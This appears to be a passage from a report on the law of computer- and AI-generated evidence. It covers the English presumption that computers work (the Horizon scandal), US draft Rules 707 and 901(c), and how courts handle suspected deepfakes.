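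Lawal and colleagues argue that the presumption allowed the miscarriages of justice to happen, and say that the Post Office and Fujitsu invoked it. The conflict between the two accounts matters less than it seems to, because a presumption relieves a party of having to prove something, so a prosecutor can benefit from it without mentioning it.

It is unclear whether section 69 would have prevented the convictions. The Post Office and Fujitsu assured courts that Horizon was robust, and they would probably have given the same assurance to satisfy section 69. A witness would at least have had to give that assurance, and the defence could have asked the witness about known errors. But a Fujitsu engineer did testify at Misra's trial, and the jury still convicted her.

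Before Horizon, the Post Office had a program called Capture, which was not networked and relied on floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who campaigns for the people convicted on its evidence, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the disks were corrupted and the program was wrong. According to the debate, as republished by Parallel Parliament, the first Capture case was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. Section 69 was still in force when Capture was in use, so if the convictions turn out to be unsafe, section 69 was not enough to prevent them.

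Mayer Brown notes that civil courts had no equivalent presumption, and suggests that this may be part of the reason lawyers finally investigated Horizon properly in a civil court. This comparison favours the critics, but the civil claimants also sued as a large group and had extensive help from experts, which an individual defendant in a criminal court could not have matched. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the legal rule from the effect of those resources.

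The presumption and the concealment most plausibly reinforced each other. A defendant needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, and that evidence was in records that the Post Office and Fujitsu did not share. Those records helped to expose Horizon's faults once the claimants' experts could examine them, but they protected nobody while only one side could read them. The stranded passenger suing the airline could be in the same position, even if the airline's log is complete and unaltered.

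### Dividing computer evidence into two kinds

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between 21 January and 15 April 2025. It did not want simply to restore section 69, because courts might now apply the old wording to every text message and social media post. It proposed to change the law only for evidence that software generates, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. Its examples were:

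| Generated by software, so within the reform | Captured or recorded, so outside it |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, e-mails and social media posts |
| Automated fraud or plagiarism detection | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports based on entries in devices, such as a hospital's handheld devices | Breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones |

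The division makes sense for a text message, where the main dispute is usually about who sent it or what they meant. It works less well for some of the other examples, such as a breathalyser, which calculates a figure from a sensor reading and so, in an ordinary sense, generates its result. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer who welcomed the review, told the Law Gazette that even an apparently simple device may contain a layer of software. Mayer Brown objects that deepfakes make it unwise to exempt photographs and video from scrutiny.

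AI makes the boundary harder to apply. If a police camera records an interview and a program transcribes it, the video is captured but the transcript is generated. An officer's report may look as if the officer typed all of it even though a language model wrote half. Lawal and colleagues warn that, under the present rule, a court could assume that the AI system worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it had not.

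The airline's log entry "agent cancelled 212 bookings, 14:02" could fall into either category. The airline might argue that its software merely recorded an event. The passenger might answer that no person saw it, and that software produced both the cancellations and the only account of them.

Lawal and colleagues propose a definition that would settle this in the passenger's favour. It covers information that software or an automated algorithm produces, rather than information that comes directly from human perception or input. It would also seem to cover the automatic time on every text message, so they want the level of scrutiny to depend on the kind of system. Complex systems that produce probabilities, such as facial recognition, would get the most scrutiny, semi-automated tools less, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules the least. This is a better reason to treat breathalysers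 leniently than the claim that they only record.

### Proposals to open the records

The simplest proposal is to bring back section 69. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to do this. She argued that a lone defendant cannot take on a corporation or look inside its "black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). That is true, but section 69 did not itself entitle anyone to look inside. It required proof that the computer was working, which a confident witness might supply.

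Lawal and colleagues focus more on access to information about the system. They want its maker and the police or prosecutors who use it to provide error reports, maintenance and update records, and transaction logs, and to disclose whether anyone can enter the system remotely or intervene in its operation. A judge could examine the evidence at a reliability hearing before trial, where the prosecution would bear the burden of proof. Independent auditors would check the more complex systems.

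Handing over the error records would have made a large difference in the Horizon cases. Misra's lawyers could have compared the known faults with the shortfalls at her branch, and the prosecution might then have had to prove that Horizon was working. Disclosing these records also costs much less than a full technical inquiry, which the court could reserve for cases where the records raise a real doubt. A dishonest company might still withhold its worst error reports, so the proposal's independent audit is important.

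The Solicitors Journal describes a proposal by Alistair Kelman, who wrote a book on computer evidence, for a sworn statement in seven parts. An organisation would write six parts in advance, as internal audit reports, and keep them up to date. Only the seventh would be specific to a case. This would spread the cost over many cases and give companies a reason to examine their systems before anything went wrong. The article claims that the scheme would cost the public nothing, which is doubtful because the scheme would also apply to government departments.

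The main objection to all these proposals is that they would slow down prosecutions. In April 2024 the previous government argued that almost every criminal case relies on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron later replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it cannot be allowed to "remain above the law". The government's objection is strong against a rule requiring proof in every case, but much weaker against a duty to disclose error records when an organisation uses its own system to accuse someone.

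### The position in late 2026

Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment in February 2026 and asked the government to propose an alternative. The next debate, on 10 March, focused on the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are conducted. Beamish complained that the government had put the 2025 review in the "too hard to deal with" category. Kidron described the new plan as a "quick fix" and asked how a person could challenge faulty evidence without proper access to the system that produced it.

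The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes*. It approved draft amendments, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes the amendments' aim as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility.

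The draft has not yet changed the law. The committee signed its next set of rules, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, on 12 June, and most of them came into force on 5 October 2026. They do not change the part on hearsay, where the new provisions would go. In September the Ministry of Justice's web page for the 2025 call for evidence still showed no outcome. The presumption remained in place more than eighteen months after the Ministry asked whether it was fit for purpose.

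Even if ministers adopt the draft, it may do little about faults like Horizon's. The existing conditions it refers to are in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 is the hearsay exception for business documents, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Records Evidence* treats a computer record as hearsay only if a person entered the information in it. Section 129 requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate when the accuracy of a machine's output depends on it. In the example of the missing £4,000, the Post Office would have to prove that the clerk had typed in the right amounts, but not that Horizon had counted the deposit only once.

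## Proposed tests for evidence that an AI system produced

Criminal courts in England presume that a computer worked until someone produces evidence that it did not. In the United States, draft Rule 707 would instead require a party that offers an AI system's conclusions without an expert to prove that the conclusions are more likely than not reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published one version of the rule in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, but neither version is in force.

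### When an expert relies on AI

Rule 702 already covers AI that an expert uses. The party calling the expert must show that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reliably applies them to the case. If software did part of the work, the expert has to justify that part too.

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, collects examples in a memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a damages expert in a Delaware patent case relied on scores from two commercial tools. He could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its scores. He understood the other, IPlytics, which its maker advertises as AI-powered. But he gave all its inputs equal weight, including the number of inventors on a patent, without explaining how they related to the patent's value. The court excluded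 his testimony. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a New York federal court accepted the testimony of an engineer who had asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. He had done so only after finishing his report, and his opinion rested on decades of experience and would have been the same without the chatbot.

*Matter of Weber*, which a New York state court decided in October 2024, also involved a cross-check. An expert for a party challenging the management of a trust had used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember his prompt, name the sources Copilot had used, or explain how it worked. The judge tried Copilot himself, asking what $250,000 invested in a particular fund would have grown to over about sixteen years. The question returned $949,070.97 on one computer and $948,209.63 on another. When Copilot was asked whether its calculations were reliable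 enough for court, the response was that experts should always verify them. The judge found the record "devoid of any evidence as to the reliability of Microsoft Copilot" and did not trust the expert's figures.

The two answers differ by less than 0.1 percent, which would hardly matter in a damages award, and some variation is normal because language models generate text partly at random. The missing prompt was a more serious problem because without it nobody could tell what question Copilot had answered. If the expert had kept the prompt, the other side could have checked whether he had asked about the right fund and dates, and run it fifty times to see how much the answers varied.

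In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in King County, Washington, the defence offered a phone video of the shooting that its expert had sharpened with AI software. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and because the software used an opaque process to show what its model predicted should be there. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, whose article Capra quotes, warn that such software can mislead by adding pixels that are not in the original recording. A blurred object in someone's hand may come out looking clearly like a gun or a phone when the camera captured too little detail to tell which it was.

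Courts in New York and Washington ask whether specialists generally accept a method, while under Rule 702 general acceptance is only one consideration. The same weaknesses would make AI-produced evidence harder to admit under either test.

### Output with no expert behind it

In all these cases, the other side had an expert to question. If the party offering the evidence had left out the expert and introduced the output through an employee or a certificate, Rule 702 might not have applied. Capra finds this indefensible because a court would then examine the AI closely when a qualified person vouches for it but hardly at all otherwise.

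The remaining check, Rule 901(b)(9), is weak. It covers the authentication of a process or system that "produces an accurate result", but the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the result accurate. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman who was not receiving her mail sent an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own address and followed it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it by mailing one to her brother. A federal appeals court held that her testimony was enough.

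That seems a fair result for a tracker, which is either found at the brother's house or not. But a single trial would reveal almost nothing about a facial-recognition program, which might identify the brother correctly and still misidentify many other people. Capra is concerned that the same low standard would apply to both.

A New York federal court was stricter in *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages that European police had supplied, along with a certificate. The defendant's experts believed that AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets and that the data had been modified several times. The court held that the certificate showed only that the files came from a storage device in Europe, and it refused to admit them without further evidence of their accuracy. The outcome was sensible, but Capra notes that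 the court may have erred in treating reliability as a question of authenticity. Another judge could admit the spreadsheets under the same rule.

Rachel Koehn Breland's *Texas Law Review* essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examines how often courts use this provision. Breland searched two legal databases for federal opinions issued between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule, and found only 19. Twelve were in civil cases and seven in criminal cases. Courts considered the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in twelve cases and inadmissible in seven. The party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two. Thirteen opinions also mentioned the ordinary alternative of calling a witness with knowledge.

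*Gogic* was the only case in the sample that involved a claim that AI had helped produce the evidence. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that Rule 901(b)(9) is already filtering out bad AI evidence. It gives some support to the view that such evidence is still rare, although the sample omits rulings without a written opinion in the databases.

### The two versions of Rule 707

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. That version was two sentences long, while the redraft, which Furman sets out in full, has five parts.

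| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it | "A product of artificial intelligence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it |
| Reliability | Refers to the four requirements of Rule 702 | Writes the four requirements into the new rule |
| Expert | Not required; in November 2025 the committee tentatively added a warning to the note that proof without one would be difficult | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
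| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the note | Required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |
| Exception in the rule's text | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof |
| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 federal statute |

The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The new exception would cover Google Maps distances, which courts already accept without proof.

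Proskauer mentions the committee's example, an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Suppose a patient offers such a report about a chest scan, and her only witness is the technician who ran the program. The report would probably help the jury, which cannot read a scan. To show sufficient facts or data, she would need evidence that the program received the complete scan. To show a reliable method, she would need error rates from tests on patients with known diagnoses. To show a reliable application, she would need evidence that the program was suitable for patients her age and for that type of scanner. The technician can help with the first point but probably not with the error rates, so under the redraft the patient would normally need an expert.

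The expert would have to satisfy only the judge. Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, assumes that a written statement could be enough, as it sometimes is for expert evidence now. The jury might then see the diagnostic report without hearing anyone answer questions about it. The committee considered a stricter version that also required an expert at trial, but members preferred the compromise. In its draft note, the committee suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. This instruction is a poor substitute for cross-examination, although the opponent could still call an expert or show that the program had given inconsistent answers.

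### What the system keeps and deletes

The draft note that accompanies the rule lists matters for the judge to consider. In 2025 there were two: whether the inputs, including the training data, were adequate for the people involved in the case, and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. The 2026 note adds three more:

- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
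- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works.

The item about records closely follows a public comment by the lawyer Robert Thies. He also wanted the party offering the output to identify the system's version, the data it received, any settings that affected the result, and the person who ran it. In the chest scan example, the doctor's lawyer could use these details to run the same version on the same scan. If the hospital had updated the program and deleted the old version, a new run might give a different answer, and nobody could tell whether the original answer had been a mistake.

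This part of the proposal is the most relevant to records of AI oversight, but it is not very demanding. It appears in a note rather than in the rule, and it would not require anyone to keep records. A company could acknowledge that its system deletes every input after a day and still get the output admitted on the strength of a good validation study. Another lawyer, Joseph Zaki, proposed that the note also mention tamper-evident records that can reveal missing or altered inputs, but the committee did not include this. His wording would also have left the decision to the judge, but it would have drawn attention to the risk that someone has changed the inputs, which is serious when one party controls the system.

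The note also says that a judge should usually exclude the output of a system whose reasoning nobody can explain, but may admit it if an expert describes how the system was trained and points to studies that show a low error rate. Capra's memorandum quotes an example of how such studies can mislead. An image program seemed to have learned to distinguish huskies from wolves, but it was checking for snow in the background. It would score well on any test that used similar photographs but fail if the backgrounds were switched.

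### How far the rule should reach

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the 2025 version without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covers almost everything. Commenters worried that the rule would reach e-mails, lorry drivers' electronic logs, fetal heart monitors and their own letters to the committee. Capra replies that they overlooked the second half of the sentence, which limits the rule to output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it. Dashboard camera video contains no opinion, so the rule would not apply to it. He is right about the text, but so many lawyers misread the rule that it would probably have caused unnecessary disputes, and the committee was wise to change the wording.

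Roth warns that some judges may take "artificial intelligence" in the new wording to mean only neural networks and so leave out conventional software, such as programs that calculate blood alcohol. The New York City Bar Association suggested instead distinguishing machines that measure from machines that draw inferences. This looks more useful than asking whether something counts as AI, since a simple program can draw a bad inference and a neural network can be used just to count cars. But some devices, such as breathalysers, both measure and draw inferences.

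Breland points out that the narrower wording would leave ordinary computer data without any reliability test when a non-expert presents it, and recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now as an imperfect safeguard. Output from the Post Office's Horizon system would probably have gone untested in the same way, because the system added up transactions and reported a balance, which is neither a prediction nor, on its face, an expert opinion.

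Rule 707 probably would not cover the airline's log either. A clerk who saw the AI agent cancel 212 bookings could testify to that without being an expert, so the log entry recording it does not replace expert testimony. The rule would apply if the airline gave the log to another AI program and offered as evidence the program's conclusion that corrupted weather data had caused the cancellations. Rule 707 would therefore do little to test oversight records themselves, though it would test AI analysis of them.

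### Whether courts need a rule now

The Department of Justice told the committee that there were only "a handful of anecdotal cases" and no demonstrated need. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see what problems arose. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) doubted that anyone would offer AI output through a non-expert or a certificate, and quoted a commentary that called it risky to try even with an expert.

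Criminal defense lawyers described a different situation. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), prosecutors often have police officers testify that they used an investigative tool as they were trained to, although the officers have no idea how it works. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing AI-assisted analysis in their cases. She accepted that a program that only copies the contents of a phone may not need an expert. But she argued that if investigators feed that copy into an AI tool to infer who the suspect's main contacts are, the result is an opinion and the court should test it as one.

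These accounts are compatible, because civil lawyers can usually afford an expert and have good reason to call one, while a police officer is already available to testify. Of the commenters who addressed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it was too early for one.

Rule 707 might keep a false facial recognition match from a jury, but it would not prevent an arrest based on one. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued police in St. Louis after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a false match. He alleged that the database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and that the officers had no training in the software. A court allowed his claim for failure to train to proceed.

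The Department also argued that existing rules are sufficient, citing Rules 901(b)(9), 403, and 611(a). Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence whose risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value, and Rule 611(a) lets a judge manage how parties present evidence. Capra's answer on Rule 403 is convincing. Judges applying it have to assume that the evidence is true, and an appeals court has reversed a trial judge who used it to exclude a birth certificate he did not trust. Capra had earlier found 25 kinds of action that courts had taken under Rule 611(a), and excluding unreliable evidence was not among them.

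Waiting also has a drawback, because federal rules take years to make. When Capra wrote his memorandum in April 2026, the earliest a revised rule could take effect was December 2028. Breland now gives the earliest date as December 2029.

### Whether to insist on an expert

Many opponents feared that the 2025 version would invite weak evidence. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said that it "incentivizes the removal of experts from the trial process". Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, objected that the text was permissive and that cautious language in a note could not fix it. Roth and Capra reply that parties can already offer AI output without an expert, and that the rule would add a hurdle where there is almost none. They are right about the law, but a lawyer who had never thought of offering AI output without an expert might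 have read the 2025 version as permission. The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert reduces that risk.

Some commenters wanted the rule to require an expert every time. The ACLU, which otherwise strongly supported the rule, argued that nobody can cross-examine a document and that the documents about a police tool often come from the company selling it. Capra thought an absolute requirement would not last, because better ways of validating AI may appear. Feigenson and Carney make a similar case with a comparison from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a traveller might sensibly prefer an aircraft that has completed 100 safe flights to an untried one with a detailed explanation of why it is safe.

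The comparison is good, but it holds only if someone has watched the flights. Feigenson and Carney themselves report that AI programs used in the justice system have had little independent testing, partly because companies keep their code secret. For now, the ACLU's position and the redraft should lead to the same result in nearly every case. They would differ only where strong independent studies exist, and in those cases an expert might not add enough information to justify the expense.

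Lawyers for injured people said the rule would make claims more expensive to bring. The Department of Justice also worried about expense, because it might have to call one expert to defend the AI and another to give an opinion based on it. Roth answers that parties already have these arguments whenever an expert relies on software. That does not help a plaintiff who now manages without an expert, but that plaintiff saves money by leaving the other side with nobody to question.

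Others accepted the need for a test but thought Rule 702 was the wrong one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that the rule was written for human experts and does not mention training data. Capra considers the rule's wording flexible enough to cover biased data, and points out that a separate test would create two standards for the same program, depending on whether an expert testified about it. The second argument is stronger. The note's specific questions about data, validation and records also resolve much of the Center's objection, provided that judges read them.

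### The decision to wait

On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to keep working on the redraft. The changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, which members chose not to begin yet. Furman reported the decision to the committee's parent body for its meeting on 3 and 4 June. Instead of going out for comment, the redraft went to an October symposium, along with a separate draft on fabricated evidence. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* proposed an agenda for the symposium.

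In the meantime, judges decide case by case. The law firm Baker Botts reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema told lawyers in June 2026 that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, did not plan any standing orders on AI. If an officer presents a facial-recognition match there without understanding the program, one judge may ask for proof of its error rate, as the court in *Gogic* asked for proof of accuracy, while another may accept that the program seemed to work before.

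## Proposed rules for evidence that may be fabricated

Rule 707 would apply when a party admits that AI produced its evidence. Draft Rule 901(c) covers cases where one side offers a recording, image or document as genuine and the other says generative AI fabricated it. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules concluded that federal courts did not need Rule 901(c) yet. It has kept working on the wording so that a text will be ready if deepfakes become common.

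### A disputed voicemail

Suppose a woman sues her former employer in federal court, claiming that her manager dismissed her because she was pregnant. Her main exhibit is a voicemail in which a man who sounds like the manager says, "We can't keep you on with a baby coming." A colleague who worked with the manager for six years identifies the voice as his. The manager says he never left the message.

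Under the current Rule 901, the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could believe the colleague. A reasonable juror could, so the jury hears the voicemail. The manager can testify that it is fake and call an expert to support him, but that evidence affects only how much weight the jury gives the message.

The draft, which Furman sets out in full, adds two steps. First, the manager must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" by generative AI. If he only calls the voicemail a deepfake, the ordinary rule applies. But suppose the phone company has no record of a call from him that week, and the woman can produce only an audio file on a laptop, not the message on her phone. A reasonable juror could conclude that someone made the file with a voice-cloning program, so the manager has probably met this requirement.

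The woman must then persuade the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. Her colleague's testimony will not ordinarily be enough at this step, because a good clone would fool the colleague too. The woman needs stronger proof, such as the phone itself or a copy of the message from the phone company's server. If the judge thinks the chances are even, the jury will not hear the voicemail.

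| What the two sides show | Present rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague knows the voice; the manager only says "deepfake" | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| The colleague knows the voice; the manager shows that there is no record of a call and no original message | Jury hears it | Judge probably excludes it |
| As above, but the phone company finds the message on its server | Jury hears it | Judge probably admits it |

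If the judge admits the voicemail, the manager can still tell the jury it is fake. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, which a defendant can call coerced at trial after the judge has ruled it voluntary. The draft also applies to items admitted by certificate under Rule 902, so the woman could not avoid it by having a technician certify the file.

In the second row of the table, the draft could exclude true evidence. The voicemail may be real, and the woman may have lost the original when she changed phones. A jury would now hear her explain that, but under the draft a doubtful judge would exclude the voicemail. Companies with good archives would face this risk less often than individuals.

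Paul Grimm, the retired judge who wrote the *Lorraine* opinion, and Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, proposed a different second step. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) explain why they find the existing rules a poor fit for suspected fakes. Once a jury could reasonably find fabrication, their rule would admit the item only if its "probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the challenger, in the wording that NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) gives. The committee's test seems easier to apply. The voicemail has great probative value if it is real and none if it is fake, so a judge weighing that value has to estimate the chance of fabrication anyway.

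### What counts as evidence of fabrication

The first step is meant to stop baseless challenges, but Furman suggested that a defendant might pass it fairly easily by swearing that he is not the person in a video. Capra, the committee's reporter, replied that the judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient. That requirement may not stop many challenges, because the judge cannot weigh credibility under the looser standard. If the manager swears that he never left the voicemail, and a reasonable juror could believe him, the judge has little ground for demanding more. The judge could insist on evidence that AI in particular made the recording, but the manager has no way of knowing how it was made.

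Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, asked how anyone could make the required showing if good fakes are undetectable. Capra pointed to circumstances such as the device an item came from. A memo he wrote on 15 September 2026, which Brinsa describes, proposes listing eight possible signs in the committee's note. Two of them concern what a person might see or hear: unexplained edits or compression marks, and faults in the sound or its timing. The other six are:

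- missing or odd metadata (the technical details stored with a file);
- inconsistent timestamps;
- a copy offered without the original file;
- gaps in the record of who held the item;
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools;
- independent evidence that contradicts the item.

Opponents can use the list to decide what to request, but several of the signs have innocent explanations. Messaging apps often strip metadata and compress recordings, and so many people use AI tools that having one is weak evidence of fabrication. A judge who treated any single sign as sufficient would force many honest parties to meet the higher standard.

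The difficulty of the first step will depend on who the opponent is. The manager knows whether he left the message and can deny it under oath. If a carer produces a recording in which a dead man promises her his house, his children don't know whether he said it. They would have to find a technical fault or a contradiction, perhaps by paying an expert.

Limiting the draft to generative AI creates another problem. In the Texas case mentioned earlier, an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, but nobody has shown that AI made them. A defendant in that position might prove that a recording was false and still not qualify for the higher standard. At the May meeting, Furman asked whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra worried that this would unsettle existing law, for example on social media posts. He also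 argued that AI fabrications deserve special treatment because they are easier to make and harder to detect. That may be true in general, but a recording spliced by hand does the same harm to an innocent defendant.

### The liar's dividend

People can now easily dismiss genuine recordings as fake. This advantage, called the liar's dividend, could help a guilty person even if nobody fabricated evidence. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics, said in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that lawyers could claim authentic police body-camera footage is fake, and that the argument might succeed where people distrust the police. In one criminal case that the committee discussed, a defendant said a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. The court left the claim to the jury.

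The draft rule's first step protects a genuine recording from an unsupported challenge to its admission. It does not stop a lawyer from telling jurors that nobody can trust video any more, and the draft note relies on judges' existing powers to deal with such arguments. If a party offers evidence to support such a general claim, the judge may exclude it under Rule 403 as distracting or confusing. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

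Judges can also control what lawyers say in argument. The note cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

These powers deal with lawyers well enough, but they cannot remove suspicions that jurors bring with them. The note could at least suggest instructing jurors to judge a recording on the evidence about that recording. The Canadian Judicial Council gives judges similar guidance, which Lee summarises. A court should decide a claim of fabrication on the rest of the evidence, and should not accept it just because the technology exists or brush it aside.

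### What federal judges reported

The committee is reluctant to act largely because of a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Of the 931 judges who replied, only 15 had faced a deepfake challenge. Two-thirds of those 15 had seen just one during 2024 and 2025, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

The researchers traced four of the cases, and Esquire Solutions describes three of them. None of the three is a clear example of a court detecting an AI fake. In one, the judge rejected an expert's report as late and never decided whether AI had altered the material. Another concerned a clip that someone had only zoomed in on. The third was the Texas case, *United States v. Hernandez*.

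Of the 889 responding judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 487 (55 percent) wanted to amend the rules, compared with 5 of the 15 who had faced one. Esquire Solutions interprets this as caution among the judges who know the problem best, but the second group is so small that three more judges in favor would have made a majority, so its result deserves little weight.

The survey also covered what a challenger should have to show. Of 914 judges without experience, 82 percent would require something before looking into a claim of fabrication. The judges' written answers only partly support Esquire Solutions' conclusion that judges have already adopted the draft's approach on their own. In about 42 percent of the 679 descriptions, judges asked for minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, but in another 35 percent they would accept a reasonable argument. The draft requires evidence,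 so it would exclude some challenges that these judges would hear.

### Whether people or software can spot a fake

Rule 901(c) would move a difficult decision from the jury to the judge. Capra defended this by arguing that judges see many disputes and will gain experience, while jurors usually see one. New research casts doubt on how much experience will help. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026).

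Overall, participants did slightly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio, and below it on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as real, but to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. People with legal training did no better than the rest. Participants were most confident about the kind of material they judged least accurately, so a juror who feels sure about a video is no more reliable than one who hesitates.

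The study found that people did worse than chance. If every participant judged every item, it collected nearly 50,000 answers, enough for a gap of half a percentage point to be statistically significant. But those answers concern only 28 items, and a different selection might have produced a score slightly above chance. The participants also had to classify each item without context, whereas a judge in the voicemail case would know about the missing call record and could ask to see the phone. The study is good evidence against trusting anyone's eyes and ears alone, but it does not show that judges would do badly with a full record.

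Wang, Cerrone and Sevier accept the draft's higher standard of proof but would make it easier to trigger. An opponent would need only a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI, and the proponent would then have to prove authenticity. Judges would routinely consider the file's origin, who had held it, technical screening and expert help. This would help the dead man's children, who could point to a missing original without showing that a jury could find fabrication. It would also let more weak challenges through, and so increase the liar's dividend unless judges insisted on a specific basis.

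Courts cannot yet rely on detection software to replace human judgment about whether evidence is fabricated. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* warns that these tools may give different results when run repeatedly on the same content and often fall behind new generators. Capra told the committee that even the companies that build generative AI cannot find a reliable way to detect its output.

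A detector with a low error rate could still mislead. The table shows what would happen if a court ran 1,000 recordings through a hypothetical detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings.

| Fakes among the 1,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Chance that a flagged recording is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27 percent |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95 percent |

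If fakes are rare, most of the recordings a detector flags are real. A flag is much stronger evidence of fabrication when other evidence already points to it. Courts would therefore do better to use a detector after an opponent has given specific reasons to doubt a recording than to screen every exhibit. They would also need error rates for the kind of recording in dispute, since a detector tested on clear studio speech may fail on a compressed voicemail.

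Judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, after concluding that a video submitted as evidence, Exhibit 6C, was a deepfake. According to My Construction Expert's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*, which recounts an NBC News report, she noticed that a witness in the video had a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitching movements. This appears to be the first time a court caught a deepfake video offered as authentic evidence.

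The case shows that judges already have the power to punish obvious fabrications, but is much weaker evidence that they will notice convincing ones. Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* that the fake was caught because it used obsolete technology.

### Louisiana's duty on lawyers

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaches this duty by offering it without disclosing that.

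In the voicemail case, such a duty would give the woman's lawyer a reason to ask for the phone before filing the lawsuit. Asking is cheaper than a hearing about authenticity, and it could catch fakes that the other side would not have challenged. But the lawyer may be no better than anyone else at recognising a cloned voice, and a client who fabricates a message can also lie about where the original went. The duty works best as a requirement to ask about a file's history and keep the answers. It does not cover people without lawyers, such as the plaintiffs in *Mendones*.

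### The Boston meeting

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images, according to Brinsa. She said that each company uses its own watermarking system, which puts a hidden mark in the images its models make, so there is no universal way to check content. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material, and that such output now takes little money or time to make.

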